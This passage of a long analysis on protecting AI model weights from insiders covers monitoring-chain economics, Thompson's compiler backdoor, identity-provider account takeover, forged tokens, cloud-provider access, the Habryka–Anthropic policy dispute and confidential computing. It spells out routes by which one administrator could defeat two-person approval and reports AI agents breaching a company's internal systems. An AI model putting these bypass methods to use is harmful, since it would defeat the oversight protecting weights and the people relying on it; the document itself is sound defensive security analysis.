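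At the example developer, the person with the cloud root account can act without anyone else's approval, so the smallest sufficient group is 1. That person may well be an excellent choice, but good character does not prevent someone from stealing their credentials, and it doesn't help if they fall ill and nobody else can sign in.

The final guardian can instead be a large group. Hurwicz's example is an electorate, which can vote out officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Officials who want to keep their jobs then have a selfish reason to supervise properly, so the system doesn't depend on anyone being exceptionally virtuous. He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that ended in arrests. Hurwicz thought they probably acted out of self-interest,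 because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

A company's board could play the same role as the voters by dismissing a security chief who fails to control administrators. But voters and boards mostly act after they learn of misconduct, and firing an administrator who has copied a model does not recover the copy. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter an employee who is about to leave anyway.

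### Guards who watch each other

Hurwicz briefly suggests arranging the guards in a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. The first guard also watches the third, so everyone is watched and three people are enough. He adds that this works only if being watched makes people honest.

Suppose the example developer's identity administrators review what the root engineers do, the root engineers review changes to the approval software, and the software engineers review the identity administrators. If reviewing means reading logs the next morning, one engineer with root privileges can still take the weights overnight. If it means approving each action in advance, anyone in this circle needs their reviewer's cooperation to take the weights. But the person with the cloud root account is outside the circle and can still take the weights alone,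 so the smallest group that can take them is still one person. Adding that person to the circle would raise the minimum only to two.

Strulovici (2021) objects in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that guards who watch one another in a circle have some indirect control over their own guards, which makes collusion easier. The problem is worse in an access-control system, where an identity administrator might be able to lock or take over the reviewer's account. A circle works only if no guard has power over the person who watches them.

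*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposed testing the monitor. In the article's 2010 working version, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has checked. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can invent one, and if she pays him the same whatever he says, he can skip the work. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

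Rahman's formal example has an owner, a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner asks Friday to work 90% of the time and secretly tells him to shirk the other 10%. Robinson gets about $1.11 for correctly reporting that Friday worked and $10 for correctly reporting that he shirked. If Robinson monitors and reports honestly, he earns 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 on average. If he rests and always reports "worked", he earns $1 on average and saves effort worth $1, so he does equally well. Slightly larger payments make monitoring the better choice.

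This could still leave a regress, since Robinson might cheat in a way that no test detects. But undetectable cheating produces the same reports, with the same probabilities, as proper monitoring, whatever Friday does. It is therefore just as likely to catch Friday shirking, and nobody needs to prevent it. Robinson might then make another undetectable change, but if he has finitely many choices, he must eventually reach a way of monitoring where no further undetectable change would benefit him.

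Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration tests airport X-ray inspectors by superimposing images of bombs on their screens. A developer could similarly test the person who reviews its logs by secretly adding an unauthorized account to its list of approvers and seeing whether the reviewer reports it.

The result depends on demanding assumptions, most of which Rahman states openly. The owner must commit to the payments in advance, and some of the results need arbitrarily large payments. Friday must not tell Robinson what the owner asked Friday to do. Rahman concedes that the basic contract cannot stop Robinson from buying that information, although a contract with a second worker can. Rahman also argues that in one version nobody needs to monitor the owner, because the owner has no reason to lie about the reports, but an owner who reports honestly might still steal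 the weights.

Limits on pay may be the biggest obstacle for AI developers. Under Rahman's condition for limited payments, if the owner can pay or fine a monitor at most *z*, no contract can deter misconduct worth more than 2*z* to that monitor. If *z* is $1 million, a $3 million bribe exceeds that limit. The SL5 draft considers an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion. Prison increases the effective penalty, but only for someone who expects to be caught and to stay within reach of the police.

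Strulovici's main result is bleaker. He assumes a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before, at some cost and with some chance of missing misconduct. The monitors care only about money, and any two neighbors can strike a corrupt deal, so a monitor who catches the previous one can take a bribe to stay silent. To prevent this, the reward for reporting must at least match what the culprit would pay to avoid punishment. But a large reward also tempts monitors to make accusations without investigating, and only the risk of punishment after the next investigation deters them. That punishment requires a still larger reward for the next monitor, and the rewards eventually exceed any budget.

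Ending the chain of monitors earlier doesn't help. Nobody checks the last monitor, who therefore has no reason to investigate honestly. The monitor before that doesn't expect an honest investigation, so has no reason to be honest either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first monitor. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards and punishments are limited.

The assumption about deals seems too strong for most workplaces, since an administrator who offers a colleague a bribe risks being reported. Strulovici himself concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, which is close to Hurwicz's idea of intervenors.

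### A rule that governs its own amendment

A club's constitution might require a two-thirds vote for any amendment, including one to the two-thirds requirement itself, so that no separate official can change the rule. The Update Framework, a 2009 specification for protecting software updates, does something similar with cryptographic keys.

A program that uses the framework arrives on a user's machine with a trusted "root file". The file lists the root keys and a threshold, the number of keys that must sign a change. To replace a key or alter the threshold, the key holders write a new version of the file. The program accepts it only if a threshold of the old file's keys and a threshold of the new file's keys have both signed it. If version 1 has a threshold of 2 and version 2 has a threshold of 3, version 2 needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones. A key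 on both lists counts toward both totals, so three people may be enough. A machine that has been offline for years downloads every version it missed and checks each against the one before. (The operators of the DNS root, the top of the internet's naming system, also have to replace a key that everyone already trusts.)

*Signing Keys*, part of the documentation for one implementation, Repository Service for TUF, gives an example with five key holders and a threshold of two. All five take part in the setup, and after that any two can make a change. The group can therefore still make changes after losing three keys, but so can a thief who steals two.

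If the example developer's list of approvers worked this way, an identity administrator could no longer add a name to it alone. Changing the rule would take as many people as using it, so raising the quorum would also make the list harder to change. An identity administrator who could obtain two people's signing keys by resetting their accounts could still change the list alone, so the keys would have to be outside that administrator's control.

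The scheme has other weaknesses. The rule allows two holders to sign a new file that lowers the threshold to one, after which one person can do everything. If a thief gets enough root keys to meet the threshold, the honest holders have to distribute new ones by some other channel, and The Update Framework warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible". Users also have no earlier keys with which to verify the first root file, so they must trust whoever supplied the program.

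The Update Framework's checks run on users' machines, which the key holders do not normally control. The example developer's check, however, would run on its own servers, where six engineers have root privileges and could remove it. A rule that governs its own amendment needs to be enforced on a system that the people it restricts cannot alter.

### A setting nobody can change

Some rules can be enforced physically, without a guard. Hurwicz mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tires of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and a custom among some tribes in what is now Washington state of leaving culprits without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim back. He considered such physical means perhaps the least important way to enforce a rule. They matter more in computing, where a company can build a device whose settings are permanent or destroy the means of changing them.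 Apple, for example, destroyed the administrator cards for some of its key-storage devices.

This ending makes the second premise of the regress false, because no administrator can change the setting, even if bribed. But the company also can't fix mistakes in it. A departed employee would stay on a permanent list of approvers forever, and a flaw in a permanent program would also remain. A permanent setting therefore suits a short, general rule, such as "three key holders must sign", better than a list of names.

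An engineer who cannot alter a locked device may be able to replace it or send requests around it. The lock constrains the engineer only if the device holds something nobody can get elsewhere, such as the only copy of the key that decrypts the weights. Even then, the lock does not protect a decrypted copy in a server's memory from an engineer with root privileges on that server.

### The trust that remains

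A chain of control that ends in software or a device also relies on the people who built it. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how hard it can be to check their work. Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, used the example of a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a machine runs.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that detected when the compiler was translating its own source code and inserted both alterations into the result. After translating the compiler once and installing the result, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program would then show no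 sign of tampering, but every new copy of the compiler would contain both alterations and insert them into the next copy.

His moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen another program that handles programs, or even microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where such a trick would be almost impossible to detect.

When two engineers at the example developer review every line of the approval software, they see only its source code. The person who maintains the compiler could defeat that review without being on the list of people who can change the approval software. A count of the smallest sufficient group is therefore only an upper limit, because it may miss a route that needs fewer people. The example developer's count is already 1, so the true number can't be lower, but a developer that had worked hard to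 raise its count to 3 could have a true number of 1 or 2.

Thompson's trick can be countered, as an annotated copy of his lecture mentions. One known method is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler written by different people, use the result to build the source code again, and compare the final program with the suspect compiler. Under suitable conditions the two should match exactly, and a hidden alteration would show up as a difference. The developer then has to trust that the two compilers don't both contain the same trick, so a deception that one person could have managed alone now takes at least two.

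## Identity management: who can create, reset and take over accounts

At the example developer, one identity administrator could satisfy a two-person rule by controlling two staff accounts. The same weakness can exist wherever approval software relies on an identity provider, because the software identifies employees only by the provider's message that they have signed in. Anyone who can produce that message for an employee can act as that employee.

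### How an identity provider works

An identity provider stores an account for each employee and usually for each automated program. The account lists the ways its owner can sign in, such as a registered security key, and the groups the account belongs to. Companies mostly attach permissions to groups, so a new engineer gets access by joining the right group. Anyone who can edit the membership of a group called "weights approvers" can therefore appoint an approver without changing the access policy.

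With single sign-on, employees sign in once to the identity provider and then open many other systems without separate passwords. AWS recommends managing staff identities in one place, and its IAM Identity Center service can use identities from a company's existing provider. Central management makes it much easier to cut off someone who leaves, because the company can close one account instead of one for each system. It also gives whoever runs the provider some power over every connected system.

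A typical sign-in goes like this:

1. An employee opens an internal application, which redirects the browser to the identity provider.
2. The provider checks the employee's security key and looks up the account's groups.
3. It writes a token, a short digital statement that names the account, its groups and an expiry time.
4. It signs the token with a private signing key that nobody else should have.
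5. The application checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may see, and opens a session if the token is valid and current.

The application sees only the token, so it can't tell whether an administrator registered the security key ten minutes ago.

### How one person becomes two

An identity administrator who resets both a requester's account and an approver's can use them to make a request and approve it. The approval log will record a proper request and a proper approval by two eligible people. The evidence will be two resets in the identity provider's log, and these may not stand out because employees often lose their keys.

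Requiring more approvers for account resets helps no more than it does against an administrator who can rewrite the access policy. If *r* administrators must agree to each reset, the smallest sufficient group has at most *r* members.

AWS (2026) changed its multi-party approval service to stop administrators of IAM Identity Center from bypassing approval by resetting approvers' credentials or altering the system through which they sign in. Since February 2, approvers have had to enter a six-digit code when they vote, which AWS sends to their registered email address. The code lasts ten minutes and allows three attempts.

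An impostor now also needs access to the approvers' email, which is an obstacle for someone who controls only IAM Identity Center. But if employees sign in to their email through the company's main identity provider, someone who runs that provider can reset an approver's account and open the mailbox too. The code therefore increases the size of the smallest sufficient group only if different people control sign-in and email.

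### The most powerful roles

Holders of the highest role in an identity provider, usually called something like super-administrator, can create new administrators, change the sign-in rules for the whole company and reset any account, including those of other administrators. Junior administrators often have a narrower role that covers only ordinary staff. That is safer only if the company counts people who approve access as privileged. Otherwise, a junior administrator could reset the account of an engineer who approves access to weights but has no administrative title.

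A developer that rents its servers also depends on whoever controls its cloud organization. At AWS, an "account" is a container for servers, storage and permissions rather than one person's login. Large customers group their accounts into an organization, with a management account at the top and member accounts under it. Each account has a root user, a login with full power over that account.

The customer can set organization-wide restrictions, called service control policies. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these limit permissions but never grant them, so people in a member account can do only what both the policies and their own permissions allow. The limits apply even to the member account's root user, but not to anyone in the management account.

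A company could, for example, use a policy to bar every member account from copying data out of the storage that holds its weights. The policy would stop a senior engineer with full administrative permissions in a member account, but someone with full permissions in the management account could remove it. Turning off this type of policy detaches every such restriction in the organization at once. Turning it back on does not restore them, and every account reverts to a default policy that allows everything.

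AWS also lets customers manage the root logins of all their member accounts centrally. It strongly recommends doing this from an account that the security team uses, separate from the accounts that run the company's applications. Fewer people then need to enter the management account, but one person using the security team's account may also have power over many root logins.

Account-recovery staff can register a new phone or security key for a colleague who has lost one. They first have to decide whether the person asking is really the employee, sometimes over the phone. An outsider who deceives them can take over an account even if nobody inside the company has agreed to help, so counting only dishonest employees would miss this route.

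A company uses an emergency access account when its identity provider fails or nobody with the right role can sign in. The account has very high privileges but has to skip some of the usual checks, because they depend on the system that has failed. To compensate, the company can keep the account's password and security key in separate safes with different custodians, so that signing in takes two people unless one custodian can open both safes. It can also alert several people whenever anyone uses the account.

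In 2008, one network engineer was the only person with the passwords to San Francisco's main computer network, and he refused to give them to his managers. Police arrested him in July. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it until he gave the passwords to the mayor later that month. A well-kept emergency account might have prevented the lockout. A developer that cut its administrators down to one, so that fewer people could steal its weights, would risk the same lockout.

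### AWS multi-party approval

AWS launched multi-party approval in June 2025 to prevent "any single person from making unilateral changes" (AWS, 2025). Customers can apply it only to operations that AWS has chosen. As of May 2026, the list in AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* had seven entries.

Four of these operations concern backups. A customer can require approval to create or revoke a route for restoring data from an isolated backup vault, and to attach an approval team to a vault or detach it. The other three concern a service that manages cryptographic keys for payments. They are attaching a team, detaching a team, and importing a root certificate, which determines whose keys the service will trust. AWS (2026) added approval for certificate imports on April 30, and it applies even to a requester who already has permission to import one.

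The list doesn't include resetting a staff account, creating an administrator or reading a file from ordinary storage. An AI developer could use the service to protect a backup of its weights, but access to the working copy would depend on other controls.

AWS requires the approval team to have between three and twenty members and a threshold of at least two approvals. An administrator creates the team, sets the threshold and invites the members, all of whom must accept before the team becomes active. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes an active team as "self-protecting", meaning that the administrator can ask to replace members, change the threshold or delete the team, but the request takes effect only if the existing team approves it. Requests expire after 24 hours, and members who haven't responded by then are counted as rejecting the request.

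This rule also applies to changes to the rule itself. The administrator has the most influence at the start, when choosing the members. If the rule requires two approvals, any two members can later approve a change that hands the team to someone else.

The team still depends on the identity service beneath it. If someone deletes the company's IAM Identity Center, the approvers can no longer sign in to vote, and according to AWS's *Disable Multi-party approval* the team stops functioning. This failure is safe at first because nobody can approve anything, but the company must go through AWS's support staff to get a working team again. AWS's *Troubleshooting* describes a support ticket in which the customer explains the business impact and supplies an updated list of approvers. AWS reviews the case and, if it approves, explains how to recover the team. The same process applies to a team that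 has lost too many members to reach its threshold.

Whoever reviews that ticket is doing account recovery for the whole team. If a dishonest administrator could disable the team and then submit a false list of replacements, one honest mistake by the AWS reviewer would be enough to bypass the team's approval. AWS's review may be very thorough, but it is a different check from approval by two colleagues.

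Since March 2026, AWS customers have been able to run test approvals to check whether their approvers still respond. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) presents this feature as a protection against staff turnover and reduced engagement. It should also make the recovery process necessary less often. AWS also offers a ready-made permission policy that grants full access to both the approval teams and the identity sources behind them. Giving this policy to one person combines two powers that would be better kept separate.

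Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes business data, has chosen a more useful list of operations for controlling administrators. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026), customers can require a second person's approval to disable multi-factor authentication, grant or revoke administrative roles, change the connections to outside identity services, or change the approval settings themselves. An AI developer would want to protect much the same operations in its own systems. However, Snowflake's rule covers only Snowflake. If a customer's staff sign in through an outside identity provider, an administrator of that provider might still be able to sign in as both the requester and the approver.

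### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals the identity provider's signing key can sign a token for any employee without resetting that employee's account, and every application that trusts the key will accept it.

In 2023, a group linked to China forged tokens and used them to enter Microsoft-hosted mailboxes at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private experts, describes the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

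Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process was linked to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for keys overdue for replacement. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

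The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, before Microsoft did, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider took the key when it was created. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving a probable explanation. It soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the thieves got the key, and it lacked the logs to find out. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

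While the key worked, one person holding it could open almost any mailbox on the service without a Microsoft staff account. A two-person rule that relied on tokens from the same key would not have helped, because the thief could have forged the approver's token too.

One of the Board's recommendations could increase the number of people needed for a forgery to work. The provider can record every token it issues, and applications can reject any token missing from the record. Google adopted this approach for as many of its tokens as possible after hackers attacked it in 2009. A forger then needs both the key and a way to alter the record. If different people control the two, the smallest group that can use this route rises from one person to two. Replacing keys automatically every month would shorten the time a stolen key is useful, and giving each customer a separate key would limit what it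 opens, but one thief could still use it. The Board also recommended isolated key storage, for example in hardware security modules.

### Contractors and connected software

A developer also creates accounts for people it does not employ. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, through Project Glasswing. On the day the program launched, an unauthorized group reportedly reached the model using access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of several recent security lapses at the company.

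The essay describes people gaining access to the model, which is less serious than stealing its weights. One contractor's access was enough, and the essay does not say whether the contractor knew. Two-party control over the weights would not have prevented this, because people can run a model through an ordinary service without a copy of its weights. A developer that wants to limit who can use a model has to ask who issues contractors' accounts, whether other people can share them and who closes them when the work ends.

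Software from other companies can have access too. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had used weaknesses in Anthropic's commercial administration and sales software to enter some of its internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, the agents reached salary details, meeting records and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said nobody had touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications.

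The incident does not show that the agents could have created or taken over a staff account. Human resources systems still matter, because many companies create accounts automatically when a new employee appears in the personnel records. At such a company, someone who can edit those records may be able to create an account for an employee who does not exist.

### What the remedies change

Temporary privileges give an administrator a powerful role for an hour or two instead of permanently. AWS publishes a sample tool that attaches the extra permissions to a user after approval and removes them when the time is up. An identity administrator sets the session length separately. If the access lasts one hour and a session lasts eight, an engineer who opens a session in the final minute may have working credentials for almost eight hours after the access ends.

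If another person must approve the temporary role, using it takes at least two people instead of one. If administrators can activate the role themselves, one person is still enough, but someone who steals an account while the role is inactive gets less access. The people who run the tool are an exception in both cases. AWS advises customers to keep the tool in an account reserved for identity work and to restrict access to that account carefully.

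Hardware-bound login, for example with a physical security key, protects very well against stolen passwords, but it doesn't stop an administrator who can register a new device for someone else's account. The smallest sufficient group is therefore still one person. It would rise to two if approvers also had to sign each approval with a key that the identity administrators could not replace. Someone else would then have to maintain the list of those keys.

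The device also protects only the sign-in. In 2021, the group that later forged Microsoft's tokens compromised the computer of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. The group captured a token after the engineer signed in and reused it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends binding each token to a session or request, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

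Two-person resets raise *r* from 1 to 2, so an identity administrator can't reset an account alone. The rule also has to cover creating accounts, editing important groups and changing how people sign in, since an administrator who can do any of these alone may not need a reset. It has to protect the administrators' own accounts too, or one administrator could take over another's and give both approvals. Requiring two people for every lost key would be slow at a large company, so it makes sense to start with the accounts of approvers and administrators.

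Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. That June, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. This was a sensible response because the rule applied to the people who run the systems, not only to those who use them. Alexander's announcement is not evidence that the rule worked, however. If a second administrator simply watches a colleague type, that person has to understand the commands and be willing to object. Software can enforce the rule more directly by blocking a command until both administrators approve it.

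Many companies also give each administrator two accounts, one for email and daily work and one for administration. A malicious attachment opened in the everyday account then can't use the administrative powers directly. The second account doesn't make the smallest sufficient group larger, and it can make it smaller if the approval software counts accounts instead of people, because an administrator could request something from one account and approve it from the other. To prevent this, the software needs a record that both accounts belong to the same person.

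A company can also separate administrators by cloud account. AWS describes one that lets its security team manage staff permissions from a member account. The team cannot enter the management account, control who has access to it or delete the identity service. Anyone with full permissions in the management account can still act alone. To require two people, the company could have one person keep the password for the account's root user and another keep the security key, provided that nobody else has full permissions in the account and neither person can reset the other's credential.

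## Root privileges and the cloud provider

Identity providers and approval software are programs, so whoever controls the computers they run on can interfere with them. At the example developer, each of the six engineers with root privileges on the weight servers can read the weights without making a request. If the company rents those servers, some of the cloud provider's employees may be able to do the same.

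### The layers under an approval system

A program that checks approvals runs on an operating system, which gives it memory, files and a network connection. On a rented machine, the operating system usually runs on a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps different customers' machines separate. The hypervisor depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts the computer and sets up its protections. Somebody in the building where the computer is kept can also open its case.

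Each layer handles the data of the layer above it. When the approval software looks up whether a colleague has approved a request, it reads the answer from memory that the operating system manages. Someone with root privileges can change that answer, replace the program, or ignore it and copy the weights. An administrator of the hypervisor has the same power over the operating system, because the hypervisor allocates the operating system's memory. Stricter rules in the approval software don't help, because someone who controls a lower layer can bypass them.

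| Layer | What it controls | Who usually holds it when a developer rents |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Approvals, and the program that runs the model | The developer's software engineers |
| Operating system | Every program and file on one virtual machine | The developer's engineers with root privileges |
| Hypervisor | Every virtual machine on one physical computer | The cloud provider's engineers |
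| Firmware | How the computer starts and protects its memory | The manufacturer, which writes it, and the provider, which installs it |
| Building | The machines, cables, locks and cameras | The provider's technicians, guards and managers |

The AI developer Cohere tells customers in its *Security Model* that an infrastructure provider can read anything in a host's memory unless special hardware protects it. A provider also runs a control plane, the set of administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines without logging in to them. Providers can restrict their staff's access to both host memory and the control plane, and the large ones do, but customers mostly have to take this on trust.

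The fourteen people who could each take the example developer's weights all used the company's own accounts. The count left out everyone at the cloud provider who controls a lower layer, and the developer may be unable to find out how many people that is.

### Does Anthropic's commitment cover its cloud providers?

This gap became a public dispute in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that ASL-3 would protect against corporate espionage teams, among others. Habryka argued that such teams at Anthropic's cloud providers could probably take the weights.

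Habryka's evidence was indirect. Customers could use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too, so he inferred that copies of the weights were in a large number of ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the team carrying it out would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could cover its tracks in the provider's own records. He thought a competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty. He didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless, but he complained that Anthropic had promised something else.

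*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Two people from Anthropic replied and gave different answers. Jason Clinton, the deputy security chief, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky also said that the change put the scenario out of scope, and that this was separate from how secure the cloud partners were.

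Habryka objected that "insiders" ordinarily means a company's employees, or at most its contractors. If it also covered a provider's executives, he argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies, accept their promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy. He also estimated that under Karnofsky's reading, 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100.

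Anthropic's wording favors Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote that defines its two kinds of insider to the words "internal employees". In its 2025 account of ASL-3, it classed attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks and required outside partners to have their own insider threat protections. Both choices suggest that it did not count these companies' staff as its own insiders.

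Karnofsky defended a broader definition by citing guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also thought that people with authorized access form a natural group, since they are all hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. At that level of AI capability, he worried most about individual terrorists and small groups. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve of it. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

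Karnofsky then explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". On that reading, a technician who can touch the machine but isn't authorized to see the weights is in scope after all, and so is a team of such technicians. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not confident of this.

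So the exclusion does not settle the matter, even on Karnofsky's own account. The answer still depends on whether the providers' staff can get past the security of their own machines. Another participant pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which gives AWS staff no way to reach customers' data. That is better evidence than a general assurance, because AWS puts the guarantee in its service terms and the security firm NCC Group examined the design in 2023. But a design that gives operators no way in through software may not withstand a team free to tamper with the hardware. Neither side published evidence about the machines that run Claude.

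Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version of the policy. Anthropic replaced the policy three months later but kept the same definition of a sophisticated insider, so outsiders still can't tell whether it covers a cloud provider's staff. Habryka later called the old policy "obviously unworkable", as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### How confidential computing works

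Encryption is the main exception to the rule that whoever controls a lower layer can override the access controls above it. Someone who controls the hypervisor but lacks the key gets only scrambled data. Ordinary encryption protects files only in storage and in transit, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and they are then readable in memory.

Confidential computing keeps the memory encrypted too. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from everything else on the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model this way. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.) It assumes that an attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. Put together, the steps are roughly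 these:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a key service.
2. The developer builds the program that will load and run the model, and calculates its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. A rule in the key service allows the key to go only to a program with that measurement.
3. The provider's computer loads the program into an enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and disables the debugging tools that could expose what the program is doing.
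4. The hardware measures the loaded program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the result. The statement also contains a temporary public key from inside the enclave.
5. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the program in the enclave can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model.

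Large models run mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU as well as the links between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation succeeds. *C8s* (2026) explains that the GPU must be paired with a main processor that supports confidential computing, and that the attestation ultimately depends on that processor.

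### Who still has to be trusted

If everything works, the host's administrators no longer have to be trusted. They can still switch the machine off, but they can't read the weights or change the program without being detected. This applies to the provider's hypervisor engineers, but it applies to the developer's own root engineers only if they have no privileges inside the enclave. The enclave is often an entire virtual machine, and anyone with root privileges inside that machine has access to what the enclave protects. The approved program therefore must not include any way for an engineer to log in.

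The chip maker stays in the trusted group and becomes more important, because it designs the isolation and vouches for the keys that sign attestations. Someone who stole such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected. Whoever builds and signs the approved program also joins the group, since a program that can decrypt the weights can also leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the provider each build the program from the same source code and compare the results, so that neither has to trust the other's copy.

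The easiest administrator to overlook is the one who can edit the rule in step 2. Like AWS's key administrators, this person can add a permission to decrypt. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker bypasses a correctly working enclave by taking over the developer's main cloud account, finding the encrypted weights in storage, and granting that account permission to decrypt them.

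They consider three places for the key service:

- The cloud provider can run it, which is the most convenient choice. But the provider then has physical and network access to the service that is supposed to keep the weights from it.
- The developer can run it on its own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of a malicious policy edit, which seems too generous, because somebody administers that machine too. It does take the power away from the cloud provider and the cloud account.
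- It can run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this, but it is harder to build.

At the example developer, confidential computing with a cloud-run key service would close the route that six engineers now have, as long as none of them can log in to the enclave. The person with the cloud root account could still edit the key policy, so the smallest sufficient group would still be one person. To raise that number, the company would have to move the key service out of that account's reach and require two people for every policy change.

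Two further gaps are unrelated to the chip. First, Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss only inference, the running of a finished model. Unless training also takes place in an enclave, the weights exist in readable form before these protections begin, and a forgotten copy or backup would defeat the whole arrangement. Second, when engineers find a flaw in an approved program, somebody has to remove the old version from the key service's list. Otherwise, an intruder could run that version again and use it to get the key.

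### What current accelerators lack

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control which parts of its memory the host may read, with no way for the host to override this "even with privileged access". Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before they reach the host. It would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The other protections depend on this requirement, because someone who can change the firmware can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

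Commercial chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the main processor's enclave to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in another company's processor can undo the GPU's protection. Manufacturers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, while SL5 calls for tamper protection around the computing cores, where data has to be unencrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe a subtler gap, in which a compromised host might be able to leak data by combining operations that are each authorized and harmless on their own. They see promise in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks and the main processor no longer has to be trusted. The other option is to restrict the accelerator to larger, pre-checked blocks of operations, which a developer could do without the manufacturer's help but might find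 complicated.

New security features take years to design into a chip, so developers that want them by 2028 or 2029 would already have to be negotiating with manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues list the timely availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. Requiring these features also gives the manufacturer more power. An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every later protection, and testing a sample of delivered chips, as the draft requires, would probably miss the altered ones if there were only a few.

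### Attacks on the hardware

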